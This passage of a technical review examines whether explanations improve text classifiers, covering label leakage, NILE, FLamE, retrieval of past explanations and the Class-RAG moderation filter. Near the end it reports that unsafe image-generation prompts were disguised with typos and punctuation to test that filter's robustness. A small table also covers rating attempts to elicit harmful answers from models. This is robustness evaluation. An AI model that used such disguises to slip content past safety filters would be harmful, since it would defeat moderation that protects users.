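On e-SNLI, a model trained without explanations scored 23 points lower when it received them at test time, and more than 40 points lower on neutral pairs. Yao and colleagues suspect that negative wording, as in "Not all babies are blonde", confuses a model that hasn't learned how annotators use it. After training with explanations, the model scored 98.1%. The explanations were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from learning to use them, which on e-SNLI includes learning to infer the label directly from the explanation.

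They conclude that even the CoS-E explanations, which earlier researchers had criticised as noisy, are useful to models. But useful and leaking explanations both raise $A_{E\to E}$, so the metric cannot distinguish them. ECQA ranks first, and its explanations discuss every answer choice, including the right one. On both ECQA and CoS-E, a model given explanations gained little from more training data. This would be expected if the task is mostly finding the answer in the explanation, which takes few examples to learn.

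Treu also omits the combination that matters most in practice, training with explanations and testing without them. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, models used this way did worse than the label-only baseline on both CoS-E and ECQA because they had learned to rely on the explanations. Rajani and colleagues found small gains in the same setting (65.5% against 63.8% on the three-choice questions, and 58.2% against 56.7% on the five-choice ones). The three-choice gain is about 16 questions out of 950, which could easily be chance.

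In most deployments, people can't supply explanations for new items at test time, so the classifier has to use either explanations retrieved from other items or one that a model writes for each new item. Retrieval avoids leakage because it never pairs an item with its own explanation.

### A generator that sees only the item

Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, a small early language model, to write explanations like those in CoS-E from a question and its answer choices. A BERT classifier then took the question, the generated explanation and each choice as input. The generator did not receive the correct answer, so its explanations could leak only its own guess, and a real system could reach the resulting accuracy.

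On the 950 three-choice development questions, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.6%, well outside the margin of error of about three points. On the test set, the method scored 64.7%, ten points above the best published result, but that result came from a different model, and the researchers did not report BERT's test score without explanations. On the later five-choice version, the method scored 55.7%, a point below BERT without explanations. Explanations from the same generator also slightly lowered accuracy on two other datasets, by 0.6 points on SWAG (choosing what happens next in a video) and 0.3 on Story Cloze (choosing the ending of a story).

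Hase and colleagues rebuilt this pipeline with T5 for both parts and found no significant change in accuracy on either CommonsenseQA or e-SNLI, so the original gain probably depended on the particular models and the easier version of the questions.

The classifier relies on the explanations it is given. When Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. A generator that guesses wrong can therefore make a classifier miss a question it would otherwise have got right.

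The results on e-SNLI are also poor. In one of Camburu and colleagues' designs, one network wrote an explanation and a second predicted the label from that explanation alone. This design scored 81.7%, more than two points below their label-only model. Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, repeated the design with pretrained models and got 86.2%, against 91.5% for RoBERTa trained on labels alone. They argue that a generator trained to explain the correct label must first infer that label. It then writes "Not all X are Y" or another such pattern, and the second network only has to recognise the pattern, so in effect the generator does the classification.

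### One explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, trains three explanation generators, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs. For a new item, all three write an explanation. For the baby item, the neutral generator might write "Not all babies are blonde" and the entailment generator "A baby is a blonde baby." A RoBERTa classifier then takes the premise and hypothesis with each explanation as input, and the label with the highest score becomes the prediction. Because every item comes with all three kinds of explanation, the presence of "Not all X are Y" no longer indicates the label.

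But the classifier can still ignore what an explanation says. Kumar and Talukdar point out that it could use the explanation's form to identify which label it argues for, and then use only the premise and hypothesis to predict whether that label is right. To discourage this, they also paired each item with explanations written for other items with the same label, and trained the classifier to score these pairs lower than the item with its own explanation.

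They tested whether it worked by replacing each explanation at test time with one of the same kind from another item, so the form stayed the same but the content no longer matched the item. The table gives accuracy on the SNLI development set for two ways of combining the scores.

| Version | Real explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, no extra training examples | 91.6 | 88.1 |
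| Separate scores, with extra training examples | 91.3 | 35.3 |
| Combined scores, no extra training examples | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| Combined scores, with extra training examples | 91.2 | 31.6 |

Without the extra examples, the classifier was almost as accurate with explanations of unrelated sentences, so it had hardly used their content. With the extra examples, accuracy on this test fell to about chance, which shows that the classifier now depended on the content. Deleting the explanations is a less informative test. It lowered accuracy to 33.8% for all four versions, because without an explanation the input doesn't indicate which label the classifier is scoring.

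Depending on the content of the explanations did not make the classifier more accurate. On the SNLI test set, NILE's best version scored 90.9%, against 91.5% for label-only RoBERTa. The gap was larger on MNLI, which has the same labels but which none of the models had trained on. NILE scored 72.9% there and the label-only model 79.3%. The generators also did worse on MNLI, where annotators accepted about 46 of NILE's explanations for the first 100 items, compared with about 82 for the first 100 in SNLI.

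### Few labels and a much larger generator

Explanations can help more when labels are scarce and the model that generates the explanations contains more knowledge than the classifier. In *FLamE*, Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) used 16 training examples per label, 48 in all for e-SNLI. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples and used it to generate one explanation for each possible label of every item. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, then received the item with each explanation and filled in a blank with a word that stands for a label. It was trained to predict the true label whichever explanation it received. At test time, the system chose the label with the highest score across all the explanations.

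PET, the blank-filling method, makes good use of small training sets. The table compares it with FLamE and with two sizes of GPT-3, Babbage (about 1.3 billion parameters) and Davinci (175 billion). e-HANS is a set of sentence pairs built from templates.

| Method | e-SNLI | e-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| PET, labels only | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| PET, human explanations in training only | 60.5 | 47.4 |
| Babbage, labels only | 56.0 | 60.5 |
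| Babbage, label then explanation | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Davinci, labels only | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Davinci, label then explanation | 70.1 | 55.7 |
| FLamE with Babbage's explanations | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| FLamE with Davinci's explanations | 84.3 | 71.9 |
| FLamE with human explanations at test time | 94.5 | 100.0 |

Zhou and colleagues report that FLamE beats Babbage by 17.6 points and Davinci by 5.7 on e-SNLI, but the two baselines are of different kinds. Davinci was trained on labels alone, while Babbage writes an explanation after its label. The label-only PET classifier is the more useful comparison, because it is the model that FLamE adds explanations to. FLamE scored slightly below PET with Babbage's explanations and six points above it with Davinci's.

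Even those six points may not come entirely from the explanations. FLamE's final prediction combines the explanation-reading classifier with one that reads no explanations, and Zhou and colleagues found that this combination improved accuracy. Combining two label-only classifiers might also have improved it. On e-HANS, the gain over PET was only 1.2 points, and Davinci with a few solved examples in its prompt scored 85.7%, almost 14 points above FLamE.

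Three of the researchers judged Davinci's explanations for 20 e-SNLI items. Of those it wrote for the true label, only 45% supported that label, but 95% used wording typical of it, such as "not know" for neutral or "implies" for entailment. The team therefore suspected that RoBERTa was responding to the wording, so they replaced nouns and verbs in the explanations at random. For example, "The man is smiling, not frowning" could become "The sailor is creating, not working". This changed only 4.5% of the e-SNLI predictions. Using an explanation from another item with the same target label changed 7.5%.

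Every item gets an explanation for every label, so such wording most likely helps by reflecting GPT-3's own judgement. GPT-3's explanations for wrong labels had the expected wording only 75% of the time. If it can't produce a convincing "not know" sentence for an obvious contradiction, RoBERTa can learn to use that failure as a hint. In that case, the explanations mainly pass GPT-3's knowledge to the smaller model, as Zhou and colleagues also propose.

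A classifier that mostly ignored the explanations and judged the two sentences would also keep its predictions when the nouns and verbs in the explanations changed. The replacement test cannot distinguish this from reliance on label-specific wording, because it never changes that wording.

### When the explanation writer has seen the label

Dhaini and colleagues reported much larger gains, and their method is the clearest case of unintended leakage. Besides the 840 e-SNLI pairs, they used 750 items from HealthFC, a dataset of health claims that medical experts labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. Four language models generated the explanations for both the training and test items.

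The prompt for these models included the correct label of each item, written as a number from 0 to 2, and an instruction not to hint at it. The models did not always follow that instruction. For a claim that masks can reduce coronavirus infections, labeled "supported", Llama 3 wrote that the claim "is supported by the evidence".

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, relative to the same classifiers without explanations. The encoders are four fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa. The language models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3) classified without fine-tuning. The generated explanations come from prompts without solved examples.

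| Source of explanations | Encoders, e-SNLI | Encoders, HealthFC | Language models, e-SNLI | Language models, HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +29.0 | +2.7 | +15.5 | −9.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +19.4 | +4.6 | −7.1 | −7.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | +11.3 | +6.0 | −10.0 | +5.2 |
| Mixtral | +11.9 | +5.6 | −12.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +8.7 | +3.9 | −15.5 | −4.3 |

On e-SNLI, encoders given GPT-4o mini's explanations gained 17.1 when the prompt included four solved examples, down from 19.4 without them. These gains do not predict what a deployed system would achieve, because the prompt requires the item's label, which is unknown for new items.

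Dhaini and colleagues did not report a classifier that reads only the explanations, so it is uncertain how much of the gain is leakage. The pattern across the columns suggests that a good deal of it is, at least on e-SNLI. If the generated explanations were clear arguments for the right label, language models should have benefited too, but their accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. The encoders trained on about 670 pairs with their explanations and could learn which phrasing goes with which label, while the language models had no such training. The language models were also more accurate to begin with, so explanations could help them less and confusing ones could hurt them more.

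Dhaini and colleagues also tried randomly chosen explanations, which worked worse than the real ones, and they conclude that the content matters. This result does not rule out leakage, because a random explanation usually signals the wrong label. Drawing it from items with the same label, as Kumar and Talukdar did, would have kept the label signal and removed only the content.

On HealthFC the gains are smaller, and the standard deviations across the encoders are four to six points, so the ranking of the sources is unreliable. The human explanations summarise medical evidence that the classifier may not have, since the team gave it only the five most relevant sentences from each set of long articles. Some of the benefit could therefore come from real information, but that information would be unavailable for a new claim unless someone had read the articles.

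### Judges that read generated explanations

A model that writes explanations can also learn from human labels without receiving them as input. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to predict how people would rate a text, such as a summary or a chatbot conversation. A large teacher model first assesses each training item on several criteria. For summaries, it gives a short comment and a score for each of accuracy, coherence and coverage. One small model, the rating module, learns to predict the human rating from the item and the teacher's assessment. Another, the explainer, learns to write assessments like the teacher's.

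At test time the explanation comes from the explainer, which sees only the item. The human ratings affect the explainer through a reward during training. After it writes an explanation $e$ for an item $x$ with human rating $r$, it receives

$$R=\ln p(r\mid x,e)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the rating module gives to the human rating. If a better explanation raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward rises from −1.61 to −0.69. Hase and colleagues had tried a similar reward, but theirs subtracted a term for how well the explanation alone predicted the answer. They needed that penalty because they wanted explanations that say more than the answer. Here the aim is an accurate rating, and an explainer that hints at its own estimate does no harm if the estimate is good.

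The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The text tasks used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the image task used the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

| Task | Ratings only | Explainer that imitates the teacher | Explainer also trained with the reward | Teacher, prompted directly |
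|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.246 | 0.464 | 0.480 | 0.439 |
| Success of attempts to elicit harmful answers | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.709 | 0.642 |
| Readers' ratings of books | 0.286 | 0.251 | 0.346 | 0.199 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.199 | 0.287 | 0.315 | 0.257 |

On two of the four tasks, the small model did worse when it only imitated the teacher than when it had no explanations. With the reward, explanations beat the ratings-only model on all four tasks, and the 95% intervals for the gains all exclude zero. The largest gain was on summaries, where the models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. The teacher's general knowledge probably carried over to news better than patterns learned from Reddit ratings.

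However, the comparison does not isolate the value of the written reasons, because the teacher's assessments also include scores. The explainer therefore learns to predict the teacher's verdict, which the ratings-only model never had access to. A baseline trained on the teacher's scores without the comments would show how much the comments add. An independent language model judged most of the explanations useful, accepting 98% of them for summaries and 85% for the harmful-answer task, so the reward had not turned them into text that only the models could interpret. But that check concerns how the explanations read, and a readable comment next to a score may contribute nothing to the rating.

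## Retrieving past explanations for a new input

A classifier can also read explanations that people wrote for earlier items. For example, e-SNLI contains a second pair about hair. Its premise describes a girl fixing her hair before walking up the stairs, and its hypothesis is "A girl has blonde hair." The label is neutral, and the explanation is "Not all girls have blonde hair." A system could retrieve this explanation for the baby item and pass it to the classifier with that item's premise and hypothesis. The classifier might then work out that a pair is neutral when the premise doesn't give the hair colour.

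Retrieval avoids label leakage. It also suits large collections of explanations, which is one reason Hase and Bansal favour it. The classifier processes only the best-matching explanations, whereas ExpBERT must process each input once per explanation.

### Averaging over the best matches

For an item $x$, the system retrieves the $k$ explanations that match it best and averages the classifier's predictions over them:

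$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\theta(y\mid x,e)\;p_\eta(e\mid x)$$

The classifier, a RoBERTa model with parameters $\theta$, takes the item $x$ and an explanation $e$ as input and assigns label $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y\mid x,e)$. The retriever, which has separate parameters $\eta$, determines how much each prediction counts. Using only the top $k$ explanations is an approximation that works only if a few explanations should get most of the weight.

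The retriever is a version of Sentence-BERT, a network trained to turn sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Let $f(x)$ and $f(e)$ be the embeddings of the item and the explanation, scaled to length one. Their product $s_e=f(e)^{\top}f(x)$ lies between −1 and 1, and the weight of an explanation is

$$p_\eta(e\mid x)=\frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{e'}\exp(s_{e'})}$$

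Suppose the system retrieves three explanations for the baby item, with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their weights are 0.426, 0.316 and 0.258. If the classifier gives "neutral" a probability of 0.9 with the first explanation, the sentence about girls, and 0.6 and 0.5 with the other two, the combined probability is 0.70. Since every score lies between −1 and 1, no explanation can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, so a poor match among the top $k$ still affects the result.

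Both networks train on the ordinary loss, $L=-\ln p(y\mid x)$, and nobody has to mark which explanations are relevant. The slope of the loss with respect to one explanation's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_e}=p_\eta(e\mid x)\left(1-\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x,e)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The slope is negative when the classifier does better with that explanation than on average, and training then raises the explanation's score. In the example, the slope is −0.12 for the sentence about girls and +0.07 for the weakest match, so the retriever will next score the first a little higher and the second a little lower. Every update also makes the stored embeddings slightly out of date, so Hase and Bansal recompute all of them several times per pass through the data. Five passes over all of e-SNLI took seven days on one GPU.

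The system can also put several explanations into one input. With $C$ explanations per input and $k$ inputs, it retrieves $Ck$ explanations and divides them into $k$ sets, best matches first. Alternatively, it can process the item with one explanation at a time and average the network's internal outputs before predicting.

During training, the system excludes each item's own explanation from retrieval. Otherwise the best match for the baby item would often be its own explanation, "Not all babies are blonde", and the classifier would learn to rely on information that is unavailable at test time.

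### A task that needs explanations

Hase and Bansal first tested the method on an artificial task, where they could control what the explanations contain. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label is 1 if one particular integer occurs more often than another. The difficulty is finding out which two integers to compare.

One sequence starts with 962, the index, and then 1, the indicator. The other 18 integers include two 80s, one 40, seven 17s and two 27s. The explanation is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27), which means that the label of a sequence with index 962 depends on 80 and 40 if the indicator is 1, and on 17 and 27 if it is 2. Here the indicator is 1 and there are more 80s than 40s, so the label is 1. The distractor pair, 17 and 27, gives the same label for this sequence, but across the dataset it matches the right pair's label only half the time.

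The index is like a question's topic, which makes retrieval possible, and the indicator is like the question itself. The training set has 5,000 sequences and 500 different indexes, so ten sequences share each explanation. A classifier could solve the task without explanations by memorising the four integers for every index. With only a few indexes, RoBERTa did as well without explanations as when every input included the right integers, but with 500 it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

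| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No explanations, 5,000 training sequences | about 62% |
| No explanations, 50,000 training sequences | 87.11% |
| Retrieved explanations, 5,000 training sequences | over 98% |
| The same, with the index removed from the input | 54.7% |
| Noisy explanations, ideal retriever | about 92% |
| Explanations split in two, ideal retriever | over 98% |
| Explanations split in two, trained retriever | 6 to 8 points lower |
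| Distractor always agrees with the right pair in training | about 75% |

When the explanations were exact, the trained retriever scored as well as an ideal one that always returns explanations with the right index. Keeping the retriever fixed and training only the classifier lowered the score by about seven points. Explanations for 5,000 sequences therefore helped more than 45,000 extra labels. But together these explanations form a complete lookup table for the task, which no collection of human explanations does, so the result is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of human explanations than a prediction of it.

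The index connects a new sequence to the explanations that apply to it. Without the index, the retriever had no reliable way to find those explanations, and accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.

The noisy and split explanations imitate what annotators usually write. In the noisy version, each integer in an explanation was off by up to two, so several explanations together give a better estimate of the right numbers than any one does. In the split version, some sequences came with (80, 0, 17, 0) and others with (0, 40, 0, 27), so the classifier needed both kinds. With a trained retriever, putting both kinds in the same input beat averaging the network's outputs by 4.6 points. With an ideal retriever, averaging was about nine points worse at 1,000 or 1,500 training sequences, but the gap had closed by 5,000.

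In a harder version, every sequence had its own index and the test indexes were new, so no stored explanation was exactly correct for a test sequence. Retrieval beat the baseline by 7.6 points when sequences with nearby indexes depended on similar integers, and by 4.3 points when the integers were unrelated to the index. Real text is more like this version, because a new sentence seldom has exactly the same reason for its label as an old one.

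### Warm-up and the choice of feature

Training both networks from the first step failed, and the slope given earlier suggests why. An untrained classifier gives nearly the same probability whichever explanation it reads, so the bracketed term is close to zero for all of them and the retriever gets no useful signal. The classifier, in turn, sees mostly irrelevant explanations and has little reason to use them. Hase and Bansal solved this by freezing the retriever for the first two to five passes through the data. The retriever also has to start out reasonably good. Adding modest random noise to its initial weights could prevent it from learning, and starting from an ordinary pretrained RoBERTa worked about as badly as starting from random weights.

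One result suggests that explanations may not direct a classifier to the feature that causes the label, although this is a common hope for them. When the right pair and the distractor always agree in the training data, the labels cannot show which one matters, but the explanation and the indicator can. Even with an ideal retriever, accuracy on normal test data was only about 75%. The classifier most likely predicted 1 whenever either pair pointed to 1. That strategy is always right on the half of the test items where the pairs agree and right half the time on the rest, or 75% overall.

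Reducing the explanation to the two integers that matter did not help, even when the distractor was uninformative. The network receives "80, 40" as two more integers at the end of a sequence, and Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that it interprets them as a person would, as an instruction to count those integers. It learned to use the full explanations from thousands of labelled examples of how the indicator, the explanation and the label go together. When the researchers added 5 to every integer in the explanations, which preserves their information, the classifier struggled with a small training set but learned the new code with a larger one.

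### No detectable gain on e-SNLI, SemEval or TACRED

The table compares RoBERTa with and without retrieved explanations on the three real datasets. Each figure is an accuracy with its 95% margin.

| Dataset | Training items | Labels only | With retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83 ± 0.71 | 85.04 ± 0.71 | +0.21 ± 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52 ± 0.70 | 86.03 ± 0.69 | +0.51 ± 0.98 |
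| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90 ± 0.64 | 87.55 ± 0.65 | −0.35 ± 0.92 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06 ± 0.56 | 91.41 ± 0.55 | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21 ± 1.62 | 75.73 ± 1.61 | +0.52 ± 2.29 |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94 ± 1.58 | 76.91 ± 1.59 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24 ± 0.57 | 84.51 ± 0.57 | +0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51 ± 0.55 | 86.14 ± 0.54 | +0.63 ± 0.78 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29 ± 0.51 | 88.59 ± 0.50 | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

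None of the differences is statistically significant. By contrast, doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 items raised the label-only baseline's accuracy by 1.28 points ($p=0.0017$).

Seven of the nine differences are positive, and they average 0.27 points, but this is weak evidence that retrieval helps. For the smaller training sets, Hase and Bansal tried two settings of $C$ and $k$ with three random seeds each and kept the best run on the development set, so they chose from six retrieval runs and three baseline runs. The margins still don't rule out a real gain of about one point on e-SNLI and TACRED, or two on SemEval. The significance test also treats the two models as if they had labelled different items, when they labelled the same ones, so a paired test would probably have been more sensitive.

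On SemEval and TACRED, each retrieved explanation came with its item's label, so the classifier could have benefited from the label even if it ignored the explanation. It still showed no measurable gain, and adding the item's text made no significant difference.

### Which precondition fails

From the artificial task, Hase and Bansal derive six preconditions for retrieval to help:

1. The model can infer something relevant to the label better from the input and the explanation than from the input alone.
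2. An easily computed feature links a new item to the explanations that bear on it.
3. Explanations written for some items are relevant enough to others to help predict their labels.
4. The classifier already interprets the explanations usefully, or can learn to from the data.
5. The classifier is good enough before the retriever starts to train.
6. The retriever is good enough before the classifier starts to train.

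They conclude that at least one of these fails on the real datasets, but they did not test which. What follows is therefore conjecture, though other experiments give it some support.

On e-SNLI, the first precondition is the most likely to fail. RoBERTa was pretrained on enough text that it doesn't need an explanation saying that not all girls are blonde, and the half a million labelled pairs repeat the pattern behind such explanations many times. The second and third preconditions are more likely to hold, because a store that size contains close matches like the one about the girl.

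Retrieval may also leak labels in a way particular to e-SNLI. Each caption comes with one hypothesis per label, so the best matches for a training pair can be explanations of the other two hypotheses about the same scene, which have the other two labels. A classifier could then learn to find the answer by elimination. The rule about an item's own explanation doesn't prevent this mild form of leakage, and the clue would be missing at test time if the test captions were new.

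SemEval's explanations name phrases such as "originates from an" and limit the number of words between the two nouns. A pretrained model can probably learn from 7,016 labelled sentences alone that "originates" signals Entity-Origin, so the first precondition is again the most likely to have failed. The same explanations did help when Wang and colleagues used them as rules in NExT, but their label-only baseline had only a few hundred labels. The fourth precondition may fail too, because 203 explanations give the classifier few examples from which to learn what a rule about word distance means.

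TACRED has only about four explanations per label, and in the NExT experiments its rules seldom matched a sentence exactly. These two facts suggest the third precondition.

The second is doubtful as well. *GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) retrieved labelled sentences for a language model's prompt. F1 on TACRED was 32.5 with random sentences balanced across labels, 33.5 with sentences picked by general similarity of meaning, and 72.1 with a retriever already fine-tuned to recognise relations. A general retriever will tend to match a sentence about somebody's husband dying with other sentences about death. Hase and Bansal's retriever had a harder job, because it had to match news sentences to rules about phrases and distances, which hardly resemble news. It could adapt during training, but only if it started out good enough, so the sixth precondition may have failed for the same reason.

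One could separate these possibilities by skipping the retriever and giving the classifier, for each sentence, an explanation whose rule matches it exactly. If accuracy still did not improve, the problem would be the first or fourth precondition.

### Retrieval that did seem to help

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, had reported gains from retrieval on the same collections. (They are not the team behind FLamE.) Their system, ELV, starts from a few dozen to about 200 human explanations and trains a generator to write more. The generator receives a text with its label and writes a reason. A BERT classifier then learns to predict the label from the text and a set of explanations. The two take turns to train, each pushing up a lower bound on the probability of the correct label:

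$$\ln p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(e\mid x,y)}\left[\ln\frac{p(y\mid x,e)\,p(e\mid x)}{q(e\mid x,y)}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the generator and $p(e\mid x)$ is the probability of an explanation before the label is known. An explanation raises the bound if it increases the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label and if the system might have produced it from the text alone.

ELV's explanation generator needs the label, so it cannot be used on a new text, and versions that generated explanations without a label often produced irrelevant or misleading ones. For a new text, ELV finds the ten most similar training sentences that have explanations, runs the text through BERT once with each explanation, and averages the resulting features. The search compares the text with other sentences rather than with rules, which avoids one of the difficulties with TACRED.

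The table gives F1 scores. The baseline for scarce labels is BERT with self-training, in which the classifier labels unlabelled texts and then trains on its own confident predictions.

| Dataset | All labels, BERT | All labels, ELV | Scarce labels | BERT with self-training | ELV with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 64.7 | 65.9 | 2,751 | 36.9 | 42.5 |
| SemEval | 78.3 | 80.7 | 1,210 | 59.5 | 66.4 |
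| Restaurant reviews | 75.4 | 77.8 | 107 | 47.2 | 59.5 |
| Laptop reviews | 72.4 | 75.2 | 135 | 42.3 | 63.6 |

With all the labels, the gains are 1.2 to 2.8 points. They are hard to distinguish from chance, because Zhou and colleagues report single figures without the variation across random seeds, and the two review test sets have only 1,120 and 638 items. In the original experiments, the half of ELV that retrieves and classifies accounted on its own for most of the improvement on TACRED and SemEval. Hase and Bansal re-ran that half without the generator and found no gain. It scored 87.99% on TACRED, against 88.29% for the baseline, and 76.46% on SemEval, against 76.94%.

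The two versions use different base models (RoBERTa instead of BERT), and only ELV lets the classifier read an item's own explanation during training. That cannot have inflated ELV's test scores, because test items have no explanations of their own. If anything, it should have lowered them by teaching the classifier to expect explanations that leak the label. The discrepancy seems more likely to come from the stronger base model having less to gain from explanations, or from luck in the original runs.

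The gains are much larger when labels are scarce, ranging from 5.6 points on TACRED to 21.3 on laptop reviews, but the re-run did not cover that setting. These gains fit the first precondition, because a model trained on 135 labelled reviews can still learn a lot from 70 explanations. However, ELV also adds a generator and uses its own method to label the unlabelled texts, so retrieval is not the only possible cause.

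One check suggests that the content of explanations matters. When ELV was trained on all the labels, randomly replacing 80% of the words in the explanations cut F1 from 77.8 to 73.2 on restaurant reviews and from 75.2 to 70.9 on laptop reviews. Both scores are worse than BERT's without any explanations. Nobody tested ELV with ten retrieved labels in place of the ten explanations.

### Explained examples against more examples

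Later systems retrieve solved examples and put them in a large language model's prompt, with or without explanations. In the most direct comparison, Wan and colleagues found that adding explanations to the retrieved examples improved results slightly, but using the space for more examples without explanations worked better.

Their system classifies relations with GPT-3. For each retrieved training sentence, they gave GPT-3 the correct relation and asked which clues lead to it. For example, one sentence labeled Product-Producer says that ideas emerged from the students' collaborative efforts. GPT-3 wrote that "collaborative efforts" suggests students working together to create something, and that "emerged" implies that the ideas are a result. They then put the sentence, label and clues in the prompt for classifying the new sentence. The clues may reveal the retrieved sentence's label, but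 the prompt includes that label anyway and omits the label of the new sentence.

One retriever was a general sentence-similarity model, with the names of the two entities added to the text. The other was PURE, a relation classifier fine-tuned on the whole training set. The table gives F1, with the number of examples in the prompt in brackets.

| Dataset and retriever | Examples with labels | The same examples with explanations | More examples with labels |
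|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval, general similarity | 77.49 (15) | 79.88 (15) | 81.02 (30) |
| SemEval, fine-tuned | 91.11 (15) | 91.82 (15) | 91.90 (25) |
| TACRED, general similarity | 31.58 (10) | 33.18 (10) | 37.44 (15) |
| TACRED, fine-tuned | 70.38 (10) | 70.97 (10) | 72.14 (15) |

With equal numbers of examples, adding explanations raised scores by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The largest gain is about the size of the margin of error and the others are smaller, since the SemEval test has 2,717 sentences and Wan and colleagues used 1,600 of TACRED's. In all four rows, using more examples without explanations scored highest, although this approach had a small advantage because the researchers reported the best of several prompt sizes.

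The trade-off comes from GPT-3's limit of 4,097 tokens for the whole prompt. Current models accept far longer prompts, so explanations no longer have to displace examples. There is some evidence that explanations help even when the prompt has many examples. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), GPT-4.1 did noticeably better when its many solved examples came with explanations, which it had generated itself from three written by hand. But those examples were not retrieved for each new item, so the experiment doesn't show how much explanations would add to thirty well-chosen neighbours.

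The choice of retriever made far more difference than the explanations. On a sample of 300 SemEval sentences, five examples from the fine-tuned retriever gave an F1 of 83.4, against 80.3 for thirty examples from the general one. PURE on its own scored 89.9 on SemEval and 69.7 on TACRED, so much of GPT-3's accuracy came from a classifier that had already learned the task from every label. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) uses a baseline that would show how much the retriever contributes, a plain vote among the labels of the retrieved neighbours with no language model.

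*Text Classification via Large Language Models* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design for sentiment and news topics. A language model wrote clues and reasoning for the training examples, given their labels, and a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the task was used to retrieve neighbours. For one film review, the clues include "so clever you want to hate it", and the reasoning is that the phrase is a paradox but still counts as praise. The model then writes clues and reasoning for the new text before it chooses a label.

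The system beat the best published results on four of five benchmarks, by 0.25 to 1.24 points. On AG News it scored 96.40%. But the comparison is with other people's models, so the lead could come from the language model, the fine-tuned retriever, the explained examples or the reasoning about the new text.

Retrieving labelled examples works less well when the new texts differ from the stored ones. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) compared a retrieval method, Set-BSR, with prompts that contain a few explained examples. Retrieval improved some results, but its gains on test sets from a different source were notably smaller than those from explanations. It also needs a large store of labelled examples, while the explained prompts need only a handful. Explanations may therefore beat retrieved labels when the data shift, though the explanations in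 this comparison were fixed rather than retrieved.

Whether an explanation written for one item helps with another also depends on how close the two items are. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) swapped the explanations in a prompt among examples of the same task. Accuracy usually fell, but sometimes only slightly, and on SNARKS, a sarcasm task, one kind of explanation worked slightly better after the swap. Explanations from a different task consistently lowered accuracy. A mismatched explanation can apparently still carry some information about the task, so the third precondition would be a matter of degree.

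### A library that moderators can edit

Retrieval also lets people change the stored examples without retraining anything, an advantage that has little to do with accuracy on a fixed test. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter built this way at Meta to catch unsafe requests to image generators. Its library holds 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe texts, each with a label and an explanation of up to about 50 words that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote after seeing the label. For a new text, the system retrieves the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model reads them and outputs its verdict as a single token.

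The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe text ranks above every safe one. On test texts from the same source as the training data, the system and a fine-tuned model of the same size without retrieval both scored 1.000. When they disguised the texts with typos, extra punctuation and similar tricks, the average scores were 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without.

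The larger effect came from new kinds of data. On the I2P++ test set, the filter scored 0.229 with its original library, worse than an older and much smaller moderation model at 0.361. Adding 1,691 examples from the sources of the new test sets raised the score to 0.791 without retraining. Averaged over disguised and undisguised texts, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.501 with only 212 added examples.

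This is good evidence for an editable store but weak evidence for explanations, because Chen and colleagues did not compare a library with explanations to one without. The closest they came was a test of whether the filter follows its library, in which they removed the explanations and reversed all the labels. Over 99% of the safe texts changed to "unsafe", so at least in that direction the labels alone were enough to control the verdict. Only 12% of unsafe texts changed to "safe", which the researchers attributed to the base model's safety training.

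The comparison on I2P++ also gives the library an advantage. The model without retrieval got none of the 1,691 new labels, although the researchers could have fine-tuned it on them. The safe half of I2P++ consists of ordinary photo captions while the unsafe half comes from another collection, so a neighbour that merely looks like a caption strongly suggests that the input is safe.

### Retrieving written lessons

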